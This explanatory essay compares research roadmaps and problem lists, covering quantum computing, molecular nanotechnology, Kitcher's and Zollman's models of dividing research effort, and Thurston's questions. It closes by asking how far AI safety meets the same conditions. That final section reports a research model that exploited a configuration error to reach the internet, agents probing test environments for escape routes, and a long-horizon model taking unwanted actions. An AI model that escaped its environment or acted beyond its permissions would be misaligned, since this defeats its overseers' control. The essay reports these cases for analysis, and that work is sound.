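| Store one logical qubit in several physical ones and correct its errors repeatedly | 2007 | Trapped-ion researchers in Innsbruck repeatedly corrected one of the two basic kinds of error in 2011. Honeywell corrected both in 2021, on a ten-qubit machine |
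| Transfer the logical qubit to another set of physical qubits with high fidelity | 2007 | The Innsbruck group made a first transfer in 2021, and Quantinuum, Honeywell's successor in this work, did it with high fidelity in 2024 |
| Run a "concatenated" error-correcting code and a simple algorithm on several logical qubits | 2012 | A Harvard-led team ran algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits in 2023, mostly by detecting errors and discarding bad runs |

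The estimate of ten qubits was very good, but the date was wrong by 14 years. Making every operation precise enough at the same time took experimenters much longer than assembling ten qubits. Google reached the panel's figure of about 50 qubits in 2019 with a 53-qubit chip, but without error correction.

The 2012 goal also named a method, the concatenated code, in which each qubit of a code is itself encoded in a smaller code, and so on. Most groups went on to use the surface code and its relatives, which *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) calls the mainstream approach. A funder that had insisted on the goal as written would have paid for the less popular method. The panel did predict that theorists would relax the requirements as they studied particular kinds of hardware.

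### A grid instead of a winner

The panel's most useful tool was probably a grid with eight families of hardware down the side and DiVincenzo's seven requirements across the top. One colour meant that experimenters had demonstrated a proof of principle, another that someone had proposed an approach but not demonstrated it, and a third that nobody knew of an approach. The semiconductor tables used a similar colour code but also gave chip engineers a number and a year.

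A second grid recorded progress through 28 steps, from preparing and reading a single qubit to running algorithms on several logical qubits. The panel kept the two grids separate because a method could do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers had already run small algorithms using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in liquids, for instance, so the method did well on progress, but nobody expected it to work with many qubits.

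The panel unanimously refused to choose a winner and said the best technology might not have been invented yet. When it revised the roadmap in 2004, it considered a more ambitious timetable and decided that concentrating on fewer methods could take money from better ones. It also declined to grade individual projects, which it considered the funder's job, and admitted that it could not schedule advances in theory.

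The funder did use the roadmap. A 2004 notice for graduate fellowships, reprinted by SAM Daily (2004), told applicants to link their milestones clearly to the roadmap and to explain how their work would "conform to or extend beyond" it. Allowing work that went beyond the roadmap left room for ideas the panel had missed. It's hard to say how much these requirements changed the research, because panel members led many of the groups that would have done the work anyway.

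### Did the plan assume the hard part?

Mikhail Dyakonov, a theoretical physicist in Montpellier, argued in *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?* (2006) that the proofs of the threshold theorem succeeded through the "backdoor introduction of ideal (flawless) elements". He wanted someone to simulate the correction of a single qubit under realistic noise, with nothing in the simulation assumed to be perfect. In *Revisiting the hopes for scalable quantum computation* (2012), he complained that prominent physicists described the theorem without mentioning its restrictions. He titled a 2014 paper *Prospects for quantum computing: extremely doubtful*.

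He was right that the theorem has conditions. Broadly, errors have to be rare and mostly independent of one another, and no theorem can establish whether a particular chip meets those conditions. The panel's own account included the phrase "under certain assumptions", but a reader of its goals could easily have forgotten it. The only convincing reply was to build larger codes and see whether the error rate fell.

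Google's researchers did this in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), comparing surface codes of different sizes and finding that Λ was 2.14. Their largest, a distance-7 code, had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. It used 101 qubits, the usual 97 plus four that help remove one kind of error. If Λ stayed the same, getting below one in a million would again take ten more steps. With a slightly smaller code, a conventional computer worked out the errors as they happened, with an average delay of 63 microseconds over a million cycles.

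This is strong evidence against Dyakonov's broader doubt, because the measurement included the chip's real noise. But his worry about hidden conditions has some support. The team also ran a simpler code, which guards against only one kind of error, at distances up to 29. Rare bursts of errors, which hit many qubits at once about once an hour, stopped the improvement. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that a machine with under a million noisy qubits could break a standard encryption key in less than a week. A machine that suffered such a burst every hour would probably never finish that computation. The 2024 experiment also only stored a qubit, without computing with it.

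### Company roadmaps and DARPA's check

Companies now publish most of the dates. IBM expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant quantum computer, Starling, in 2029. Google's roadmap has six milestones, ending with a machine of about a million physical qubits. Competitors and suppliers wrote the chip industry's roadmap together, but each of these companies writes its own, partly for investors, and can quietly change a target it is about to miss. In 2018 Google announced Bristlecone, a 72-qubit chip that people expected to run the surface code. Three years later, Google had performed only basic surface-code operations.

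DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, gives outsiders a way to check such promises. It asks whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer, one whose results are worth more than it costs, by 2033. R&D World's *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push* describes three stages:

- In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes a complete machine and argues that it is plausible. The first round had 16 companies.
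- In Stage B, which lasts a year, the company sets out its research plan, the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them. DARPA chose 11 companies for this in November 2025.
- In Stage C, a government team tests whether the machine can be built and operated as designed.

On 7 October 2026 DARPA moved four companies into Stage C, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. IBM uses superconducting circuits, IonQ uses trapped ions, Atom Computing uses neutral atoms, and Diraq uses the spins of electrons in silicon. They joined PsiQuantum, which uses light, and Microsoft, which is trying to build "topological" qubits that would inherently resist errors. Five of these six approaches had a row in the 2004 grid. None of the companies uses liquid NMR, so the panel was right to separate promise from progress. No approach has won in the 22 years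 since, which supports the panel's decision not to choose one.

PsiQuantum says Stage C involves site visits by dozens of experts, live demonstrations and hands-on tests of components, under a new agreement worth $125 million. IonQ says its agreement runs through 2029 and could be worth up to $300 million if DARPA releases the money. Both accounts come from the companies, which want investors to see the selection as an endorsement.

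DARPA's test also has weaknesses. Whether a machine is worth more than it costs depends on finding valuable uses for it, which is a different problem from building it. The initiative reports its findings to other parts of the government, so the public mostly learns who advanced and little about why. A University of Maryland laboratory on the test team may also have a conflict of interest, since it announced in January 2026 that it would help a leading quantum company find applications under the same contract. Still, DARPA can compare six kinds of hardware against one question without having to choose among them first.

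The programme's managers have become more optimistic. *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts* (Collins, 2026) quotes Micah Stoutimore, who runs the programme, as saying in March 2026 that a utility-scale machine by 2033 "now seems likely". Others are already planning for the consequences, and from 2027 new commercial equipment for American national security systems must support encryption that resists quantum computers.

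### Drexler, Smalley and the missing reactions

Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s and made it famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. They would be able to build almost anything, including more assemblers, and he warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth.

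Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and campaigned for a national research programme on the nanoscale. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom near a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. The two men then argued in four letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in the magazine of the American Chemical Society.

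Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, position molecules without gripping each atom. Smalley accepted that this would allow precise chemistry but pointed out that enzymes work in water. He asked how a machine that worked this way could make silicon, steel or anything else that living things cannot. Drexler replied that he meant a miniature factory with conveyors and computers, working without any liquid. It would bring molecules together mechanically and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping them apart the rest of the time.

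Despite the tone of their debate, Drexler and Smalley came to agree that a mechanical arm could make two molecules react. They disagreed about how many reactions it could steer to the right product reliably enough to be useful, and Smalley suspected "a very, very short list". Experiments could test this, but neither man named a reaction whose success or failure would have changed his mind.

Smalley's final argument was poor, because he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work. But he was entitled to ask for a strategy, since Drexler had calculated how a finished factory might perform and said much less about how anyone would make its first parts. Smalley also had a stake in the outcome, because he feared that talk of dangerous machines would turn the public against nanotechnology.

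### A shared name and a different agenda

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal agencies' research. It gives no grants itself. Its definition of nanotechnology covered work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres that exploits unusual properties, so it included coatings, particles and drug delivery as well as control of single atoms. Congress provided about $20.9 billion for such research between 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

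An essay in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians voted for this money with Drexler's vision in mind, while the programme pursued modest aims such as stain-resistant trousers. That is surely partly right, though the essay clearly sided with Drexler. Agencies that had to show results within a few years had good reasons to prefer materials they could already make.

In a 2003 law, Congress asked the National Academies whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as in a snowflake, so the question did not cover Drexler's mechanical method. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices. The committee also chose to consider Drexler's method.

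The committee explained that self-assembly alone would be limited because it cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal one grows with the number of parts. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining wrongly, an object of 1,000 parts comes out right about 37% of the time, and an object of 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories get round this by sorting and discarding bad parts along the way. Drexler argued that his machines would make very few errors in the first place, but nobody had built one and measured its error rate.

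The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Researchers could model the structures on a computer, but building them would take tools that did not exist, so the arguments did "not yet constitute a research strategy". The committee compared his arguments to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space travel. The comparison was more favorable than it may have sounded, because Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets. The committee also gave Drexler some support against Smalley by noting that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in ordinary watery surroundings.

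The report recommended funding researchers whose experiments could test the models and guide the long-term vision. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that this recommendation had been removed from the executive summary and so got little attention. He was not a neutral source, but an agency official who read only the summary could well have missed the recommendation.

### A roadmap without a customer

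Drexler's supporters wrote their own plan. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which he had co-founded, and Battelle, which helps run several American national laboratories, began work on it in 2005 with a $250,000 grant from a family foundation, according to *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005). Scientists met at three national laboratories, and the steering committee included distinguished chemists. The resulting plan, *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), names the semiconductor roadmap as a model.

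They asked for several lines of work at once:

- better tips for scanning probes, the instruments that can push single atoms around a surface, and ways to position them to within a tenth of a nanometre
- software for designing structures atom by atom
- frameworks of folded DNA, with proteins attaching useful components at chosen sites
- artificial versions of the ribosome, which would build new kinds of chain molecule.

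They also wanted funders to make atomic precision a criterion for choosing projects.

The roadmap's overview sorts the technology into three "horizons" without giving dates. The nearest contains DNA frameworks and sensors that laboratories could plausibly make soon. The furthest contains laptops as fast as the largest supercomputers and the removal of greenhouse gases from the air. A funder could not tell from the overview which results in the first horizon would make the third more likely. The definition of atomic precision was also fuzzy, since it included a complex device of 10,000 atoms with a few defects but excluded a perfect water molecule.

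DARPA funded some work on building with scanning probes, including at Zyvex Labs, one of the roadmap's sponsors. But no agency had commissioned the roadmap, and the officials who controlled nanotechnology funding already had their own plans. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found "little consensus" about whether the technology was feasible or how to develop it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also describes relatively little investment in it.

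Researchers reached some of the roadmap's nearest-term goals anyway. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, who attended the workshops, published a method for folding DNA into chosen shapes. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows a self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms. David Baker, who designs new proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with AlphaFold's developers. Biologists and doctors had their own uses for this work and would have funded it without a roadmap. Nearly all of it also happens in water, as Smalley would have expected, although Drexler had suggested in 2003 that self-assembly could be the first stage.

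### What the quantum planners had

| | Quantum computing | Molecular nanotechnology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shared test | DiVincenzo's requirements, which rival groups accepted | Atomic precision, with a vague boundary |
| A link from small experiments to the goal | The threshold theorem, which turns a measured error rate into a number of qubits | Calculations about machines that need tools nobody has |
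| A funder that wanted the result | Intelligence agencies, which cared about codes | A foundation and companies that already believed in it |

Quantum computing attracted a funder before it had a list of requirements. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, two years before the threshold theorem and six before DiVincenzo's list. Without Shor's result, quantum computing might have remained a small branch of physics, even with a good list. Money alone would not have been enough, though. Because of the theorem, a laboratory that missed the roadmap's 2007 date could still show that its error rates had fallen and how far they had left to go, so a funder had a reason to keep paying.

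Nanotechnology had no comparable number. Building a larger DNA structure does not show whether a mechanical arm can assemble diamond in a vacuum. Drexler's supporters could have looked for a measure that would, such as the error rate of one mechanically guided reaction repeated thousands of times, and the committee's 2006 advice was broadly consistent with this.

One of the best demonstrations of atomic placement came from quantum computing. The committee described how scientists linked to an Australian quantum computer project had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal because they wanted to use the atoms as qubits.

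## When outside direction helps or hinders a young field

The panel behind the quantum computing roadmap refused to favor one kind of hardware because it feared choosing wrongly. Some scholars have gone further and argued that nobody should steer basic research at all. Others have argued that outsiders can steer a field only at certain stages of its development. Philosophers have since built models of how a field should divide its effort, and economists have measured what happens when a funder or a famous scientist steers a field in one direction.

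### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, asks how many helpers can quickly finish a very large jigsaw puzzle. Dividing the pieces among them fails, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. Giving each helper a complete duplicate set is hardly better than having one person work alone. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each piece placed shows the others what they can fit next. Scientists do this by reading each other's results. Polanyi thought that a central authority would reduce the team's effectiveness to that of the person in charge.

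Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee what research will be good for. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel that was asked about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bombs exploded within months. This is a good argument against choosing basic research by its expected uses. But the bomb also came from a tightly directed project, and Polanyi deliberately left government and industrial laboratories out of his argument.

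Polanyi's evidence about lists comes from 1945, when the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. He helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The following year the Society circulated the lists and singled out seven new research schools it wanted. One was in analytical chemistry, but nobody mentioned this to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry at Manchester. He preferred that universities hire the best scientist available, whatever the subject, as Manchester had when it appointed Ernest Rutherford.

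Polanyi, who had opposed the Royal Society's exercise from the start, concluded that it had demonstrated an impossibility. The episode supports only the much weaker conclusion that universities ignore a dull list that comes with no funding.

The jigsaw analogy has a more important limit for a young field. The helpers can coordinate because anyone can see whether a piece fits. Polanyi explained that mature sciences can do this because each scientist can judge work in neighbouring specialities, and these overlaps keep standards roughly uniform across science. Researchers in a new field may not agree on what counts as a result, so they learn less from watching each other. Polanyi thought research stagnates in places without an established scientific opinion.

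### When a field can take orders

In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, who worked at a Max Planck institute near Munich, proposed that a field's openness to outside goals depends on its age. They called the adoption of such goals "finalization", from the Latin for "end" or "purpose", and described three phases:

1. In the exploratory phase, researchers have no theory strong enough to organise the field. They can take problems from medicine or industry as easily as from anywhere else. Chemistry before Lavoisier was like this, and the group put the cancer research of its own day here too.
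2. Once researchers have a core theory, they take their next problems from it. Outside goals now mostly distract them.
3. When the core theory is complete, researchers can apply it to countless new problems, and it gives them no reason to prefer one over another. Society can therefore choose.

The thesis caused a dispute in Germany from 1976 to 1982. The publisher of *Finalization in Science* (Schäfer 1983), a collection of the group's essays, calls the dispute "often bitter". Some critics feared for the freedom of research. Others doubted that any important theory is ever complete in the way the third phase requires.

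The history of quantum computing also counts against the third phase. Physicists had a funder that knew what it wanted and a quantum theory as complete as any, which made the roadmap's goals easier to state. But they reached those goals more than a decade late because they lacked the experimental skill.

The claim about the first phase is better supported. Cancer campaigners brought money and a practical purpose to a field with no core theory, and the money helped pay for an important discovery about genes, though not for the cure they wanted. Outsiders can apparently influence what researchers in an early field study, but not when they will find an answer. A field's phase is also much easier to identify after it has ended.

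### How to divide a hundred researchers

The finalization thesis concerns who should choose the problems, but a funder also has to consider how many people should try each way of solving one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guessing and building models, so they all use X-rays, and they are "still working on the problem."

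His point is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that 100 researchers can use method A, which is right with probability 0.6, or method B, which is right with probability 0.4. If a method is right, n people working on it find the answer with probability

1 − e^(−n/20).

Each additional person therefore adds less than the one before. If all 100 work on A, the chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−5)), or about 0.60. The hundredth person on A adds 0.02 percentage points, while the first person to move to B would add almost 2, about 90 times as much.

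The best split is where one more researcher would add equally to either method:

0.6 × e^(−n/20) = 0.4 × e^(−(100−n)/20).

Taking logarithms gives n = 50 + 10 × ln(0.6/0.4), which is about 54. The remaining 46 people work on B, and the chance of success rises to about 0.92. The last column of this table gives the chance if the experts had it backwards and B was really the likelier method:

| On A | On B | Chance of success | Chance if B is really the better bet |
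| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 63 | 37 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 54 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A funder doesn't need to find the perfect split of researchers between methods, since anything near the middle does almost as well. Dividing them also protects against mistakes about which method is better, and such mistakes are likely to be common in a young field.

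Kitcher then asks how a community might reach such a split when nobody is in charge. If every researcher uses the method most likely to be right, they all choose A. Kitcher argues that personal ambition can help the community do better. Suppose researchers want a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When A is crowded, a researcher improves her odds by moving to B. With these numbers, researchers stop moving when the split is about 63 to 37, which gives the community a 0.91 chance of success.

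A list that names one favoured method can undo this. Suppose its backers offer twice as much for a solution that uses A. The prize hunters then split about 85 to 15 in favour of A, and the chance of success falls to 0.80, even though the backers are offering more money. A list does the same harm without money if reviewers treat work on B as off the subject, or if students conclude that B has no future. The quantum roadmap's 2012 goal specified a type of error-correcting code that most groups later passed over, and the chip roadmap's focus on one kind of transistor may have delayed alternatives. Both roadmaps could have stated what the technology had to do without specifying how.

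Kitcher's argument depends on the shape of the curve. He also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If a method needs all 100 researchers to reach its full promise, and 50 take it only halfway, an even split gives a 0.50 chance of success and putting everybody on A gives 0.60. Very small fields should also concentrate on one method. With the original curve, a field of eight people should put them all on A, and a field of ten should put one on B.

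When a method makes progress only if enough researchers work on it, a lone researcher who switches to it achieves almost nothing, so nobody switches even when a large group should. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. A funder or a well-known problem list can do the same across laboratories, and this is probably the best argument for outside direction in a small field.

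### The value of agreeing slowly

Kitcher assumes that everyone knows each method's chances of success. In practice, researchers learn them from their own and each other's results, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models how this can go wrong. Simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two treatments. Each tests the one that looks better to her and shares the result with the colleagues she is connected to. If everyone is connected, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, misleading results spread more slowly and somebody usually keeps testing the better treatment. The less connected groups took longer to agree but were right more often.

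Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, partly because the study was large and looked careful. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

This qualifies Polanyi's picture, in which the helpers do best by watching everything. But in 2017 Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that Zollman's result holds mainly when learning is difficult because there are few researchers, their samples are small and the options are close in quality. Many young fields meet these conditions, so the warning applies more to them than to mature fields.

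Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's model has held up less well. It represents possible approaches as points on a landscape, where height is scientific significance, and they used it to argue that a mixture of searchers explores the landscape best. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in that argument and concluded that it had not shown a reason to divide the work. This does not affect Kitcher's calculation, which uses a different model. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson also doubted that scientists gain much by learning from one another when a problem is complex, which is closer to Zollman's view than to Polanyi's.

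A list that experts revise by consensus every year makes people agree faster. In a small field with noisy experiments, people may agree too early. The experts could reduce that danger by recording which minority views they heard and what results would show those views to be right.

### What happens when people move

In the models, researchers change methods at no cost. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for particular topics. Myers compared these topics with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. He found that it takes substantial expected funding to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. But more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

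These figures come from established biomedical researchers, who have laboratories and reputations tied to a subject. A student choosing a first topic has much less to give up. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, concludes that anyone who wants a better division of effort should concentrate on training and hiring. Most people in a young field are new, so a problem list should redirect more researchers per pound if it is published early, but a bad list will also misdirect more of them.

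Leading scientists can also narrow a field without meaning to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

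Most of these stars did not hold posts from which they could have blocked rivals, so outsiders had probably stayed away by choice. Problem lists usually need a famous author to get noticed, but the author's prestige may also discourage people who think the list has the wrong problems.

A shared test can narrow a field as well. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most tasks, researchers increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, although work on language was an exception. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. This happened without anyone ordering it, because researchers wanted to compare their results with other people's and reviewers expected them to.

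In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and David Peterson traced the habit further back, to the American government's turn to common tests in the late 1980s, which included the speech-recognition contests. They argue that this gave AI a clear measure of progress and let the field absorb new people quickly, but also discouraged researchers from exploring alternatives to ever larger neural networks. Simon Ott and colleagues reported in 2022 that, of 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language, many were never widely used, and AI systems soon scored close to the maximum on many others.

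The concentration of effort is hard to call a simple mistake, because the neural networks worked. If the field had divided its effort in 2012, it might have progressed more slowly for several years. But when researchers agree on a test, they have trouble noticing what it leaves out, because a paper about that will have no score to report.

### Thurston's two fields

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston described how one field he worked in lost most of its researchers while another gained many.

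Thurston's first subject was foliations, ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a closed book. In the 1970s he quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces can have a foliation. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, though he thought it still had good questions. People advised students not to enter because he was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

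He blamed the usual formal style of his papers, which only people who already shared his background could easily follow. He also blamed his assumption that mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject and have theorems of their own to prove.

Thurston's essay explains why formal papers convey so little. Experts in the same speciality can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, with gestures and drawings. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and hours or days to read in a paper of 15 or 20 pages, which outsiders may not be able to follow at all. Thurston thought mathematicians should measure success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

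Thurston took a different approach when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of spaces. He spent much of his effort teaching people to picture these geometries, through lectures and widely circulated notes, and left many theorems for others to prove. In a 1982 survey article he listed 24 open questions.

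In the first of his 24 questions, Thurston asked for a proof of his conjecture about the eight geometries. Perelman proved it two decades later, and the Poincaré conjecture follows from it. Other questions were more modest, and some were requests for computer programs. In the eighteenth, Thurston asked whether a certain kind of space always has a simpler structure once you "unwrap" it enough times, a question he called "dubious-sounding". Ian Agol showed in 2012 that it does. By then mathematicians had resolved all but about two of the 24.

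Mathematicians also built on ideas that Thurston never wrote up. According to *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020), he published nothing on one branch of the geometry of surfaces, and many others developed it from his outline. In a 1985 lecture he suggested approximating a classical kind of map by packing a region with ever smaller circles, and Burton Rodin and Dennis Sullivan then proved that the method works. Thurston also handed out open questions at the start of a 1983 Princeton course, so students saw them before choosing a speciality.

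Sharing intuition did not fully succeed. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained in 1993 that Thurston announced his great theorem with too few details, and that the missing proof held other people back. Thurston's essay was partly a reply to them. In *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Michel Boileau recalls hearing Thurston lecture in 1984 on a related theorem. He understood the ideas only thirteen years later, when he and two colleagues began writing out a complete proof.

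Thurston's account is also only his view of his own career. Three-dimensional spaces may have been a richer subject than foliations, and the Fields Medal he won in 1982, the year he published the questions, may have attracted people to the subject. But he was already famous in foliations when people left that field, so his reputation alone doesn't explain why people took up three-dimensional spaces.

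### When a list has helped

The clearest successes in young fields are Thurston's questions and DiVincenzo's requirements for a quantum computer. Thurston and DiVincenzo were both working in the fields they wrote about, and they specified what a solution had to achieve but left the method open. Agol's proof, for example, answered one of Thurston's 1982 questions using ideas that other mathematicians developed long after that year.

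Both also gave people something they could start on. Physicists could test one requirement at a time on a handful of qubits, and Thurston's readers had his notes, his pictures and questions both large and small. The supporters of molecular nanotechnology described a factory far in the future, and their readers had no tools to build its first part. A young field seems to need teaching to go with its list more than it needs a longer list.

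Outsiders could also tell when they had made progress. A yes-or-no question about mathematical spaces makes this possible, as does an error rate, but many of the questions that the National Cancer Institute later posed do not. Without such a check, a field relies on the judgement of its leading figures, and evidence from the early deaths of leading scientists suggests that outsiders may then go elsewhere.

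The successful lists also left newcomers results they could get credit for. Thurston could probably have proved more of the theorems himself, as he had in foliations, but other mathematicians might then have left the subject, as they had left foliations.

Outside funding helped most when it paid for people to enter a field without tying them to one approach, as in quantum computing. A funder has a good case for backing a single approach mainly when that approach needs a critical mass of researchers and the field is too small to supply enough for two.

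## How far AI safety meets the conditions

Most of the problem lists, prizes and roadmaps that worked had a stable question, an answer people could recognise, a measure that rivals accepted, funders who could wait, and somebody ready to use the result. Thurston's questions about three-dimensional spaces were stable enough that mathematicians could spend 30 years on them, from 1982 to 2012. AI safety now has people who would use its results, and good measures for some narrow problems. It is weakest on stability, because AI systems change faster than most research plans can.

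### How fast the target moves

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks completed with 80% success.

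If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months:

| Planning cycle | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | The Clay Institute's wait after publication | 6 | 64 times |
| 5 years | A Cancer Grand Challenges grant | 15 | About 33,000 times |
| 10 years | A decadal survey | 30 | About 1 billion times |

At that rate, a system that can do a one-hour task at the start of a five-year grant could, by the end, do a task that would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. After a decade the figure would be more than 500,000 years, which nobody could test and probably means nothing. This arithmetic is meant to illustrate how badly long plans fit a fast-changing subject, not to forecast progress.

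METR also says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 the best system had reached that point. Forecasts depend on the assumed growth rate. Doubling every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025, gives 11-fold growth in two years, while doubling every 89 days gives nearly 300-fold growth. Even at the slower rate, people who finish a two-year project will be applying their results to very different systems from the ones they started with.

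Fixed tests become obsolete just as quickly. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the corrected set, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This was 14 months after the tier's release and about three months after its correction.

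A perfect score on a mathematics test at least shows that the system can solve those problems, whereas a perfect score on a safety test may mean either that the problem is gone or that the test no longer detects it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees began using a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that none of the company's tests had caught before release. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Researchers could hardly have listed these failures two years earlier, when models stopped working on tasks much sooner.

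Some safety questions should last longer than others. AISI's Alignment Project publishes research problems and funds work on them. One of its problem pages, *Learning Theory*, is about why a model that behaves well in training may behave badly elsewhere. Current models all learn through many small adjustments to their parameters, so this question should stay relevant for several generations of models. A question about how to protect one model against one trick may no longer matter when the next model is released.

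### Recognising an answer

Some of the Alignment Project's questions would have recognisable answers. For example, AISI asks for a mathematical upper limit on how fast models forget safety rules when people train them further. Other questions have no obvious stopping point, such as how likely language models are to develop deceptive tendencies.

Even a proof can leave much of the practical problem unsolved. For some versions of debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, theorems show that a property such as honesty will hold in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.1% and a system takes a million actions a day, it could be dishonest 1,000 times a day. AISI therefore also asks how to limit what a system can do in those cases.

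Nobody has an equivalent of Lean for the claim "this model is safe". Lean needs an exact statement to check, but a model's safety depends on what people ask it to do, what software they connect it to and which harms they count.

The closest substitute is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries, but people have to judge the evidence, and two competent reviewers may disagree. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) treats them as an aspiration and acknowledges that it's hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

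A recent incident illustrates one reason. After one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. They found several unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the Brotli flaw to run their own code. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February but had not released a new version. Anyone who had written a safety case claiming that models could not escape would probably have relied on Brotli without knowing it.

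### A measure that rivals accept

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed a common measure of capability called perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a text as N pieces, called tokens, and gives probability p₁ to the token that really comes first, p₂ to the second, and so on. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

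A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better.

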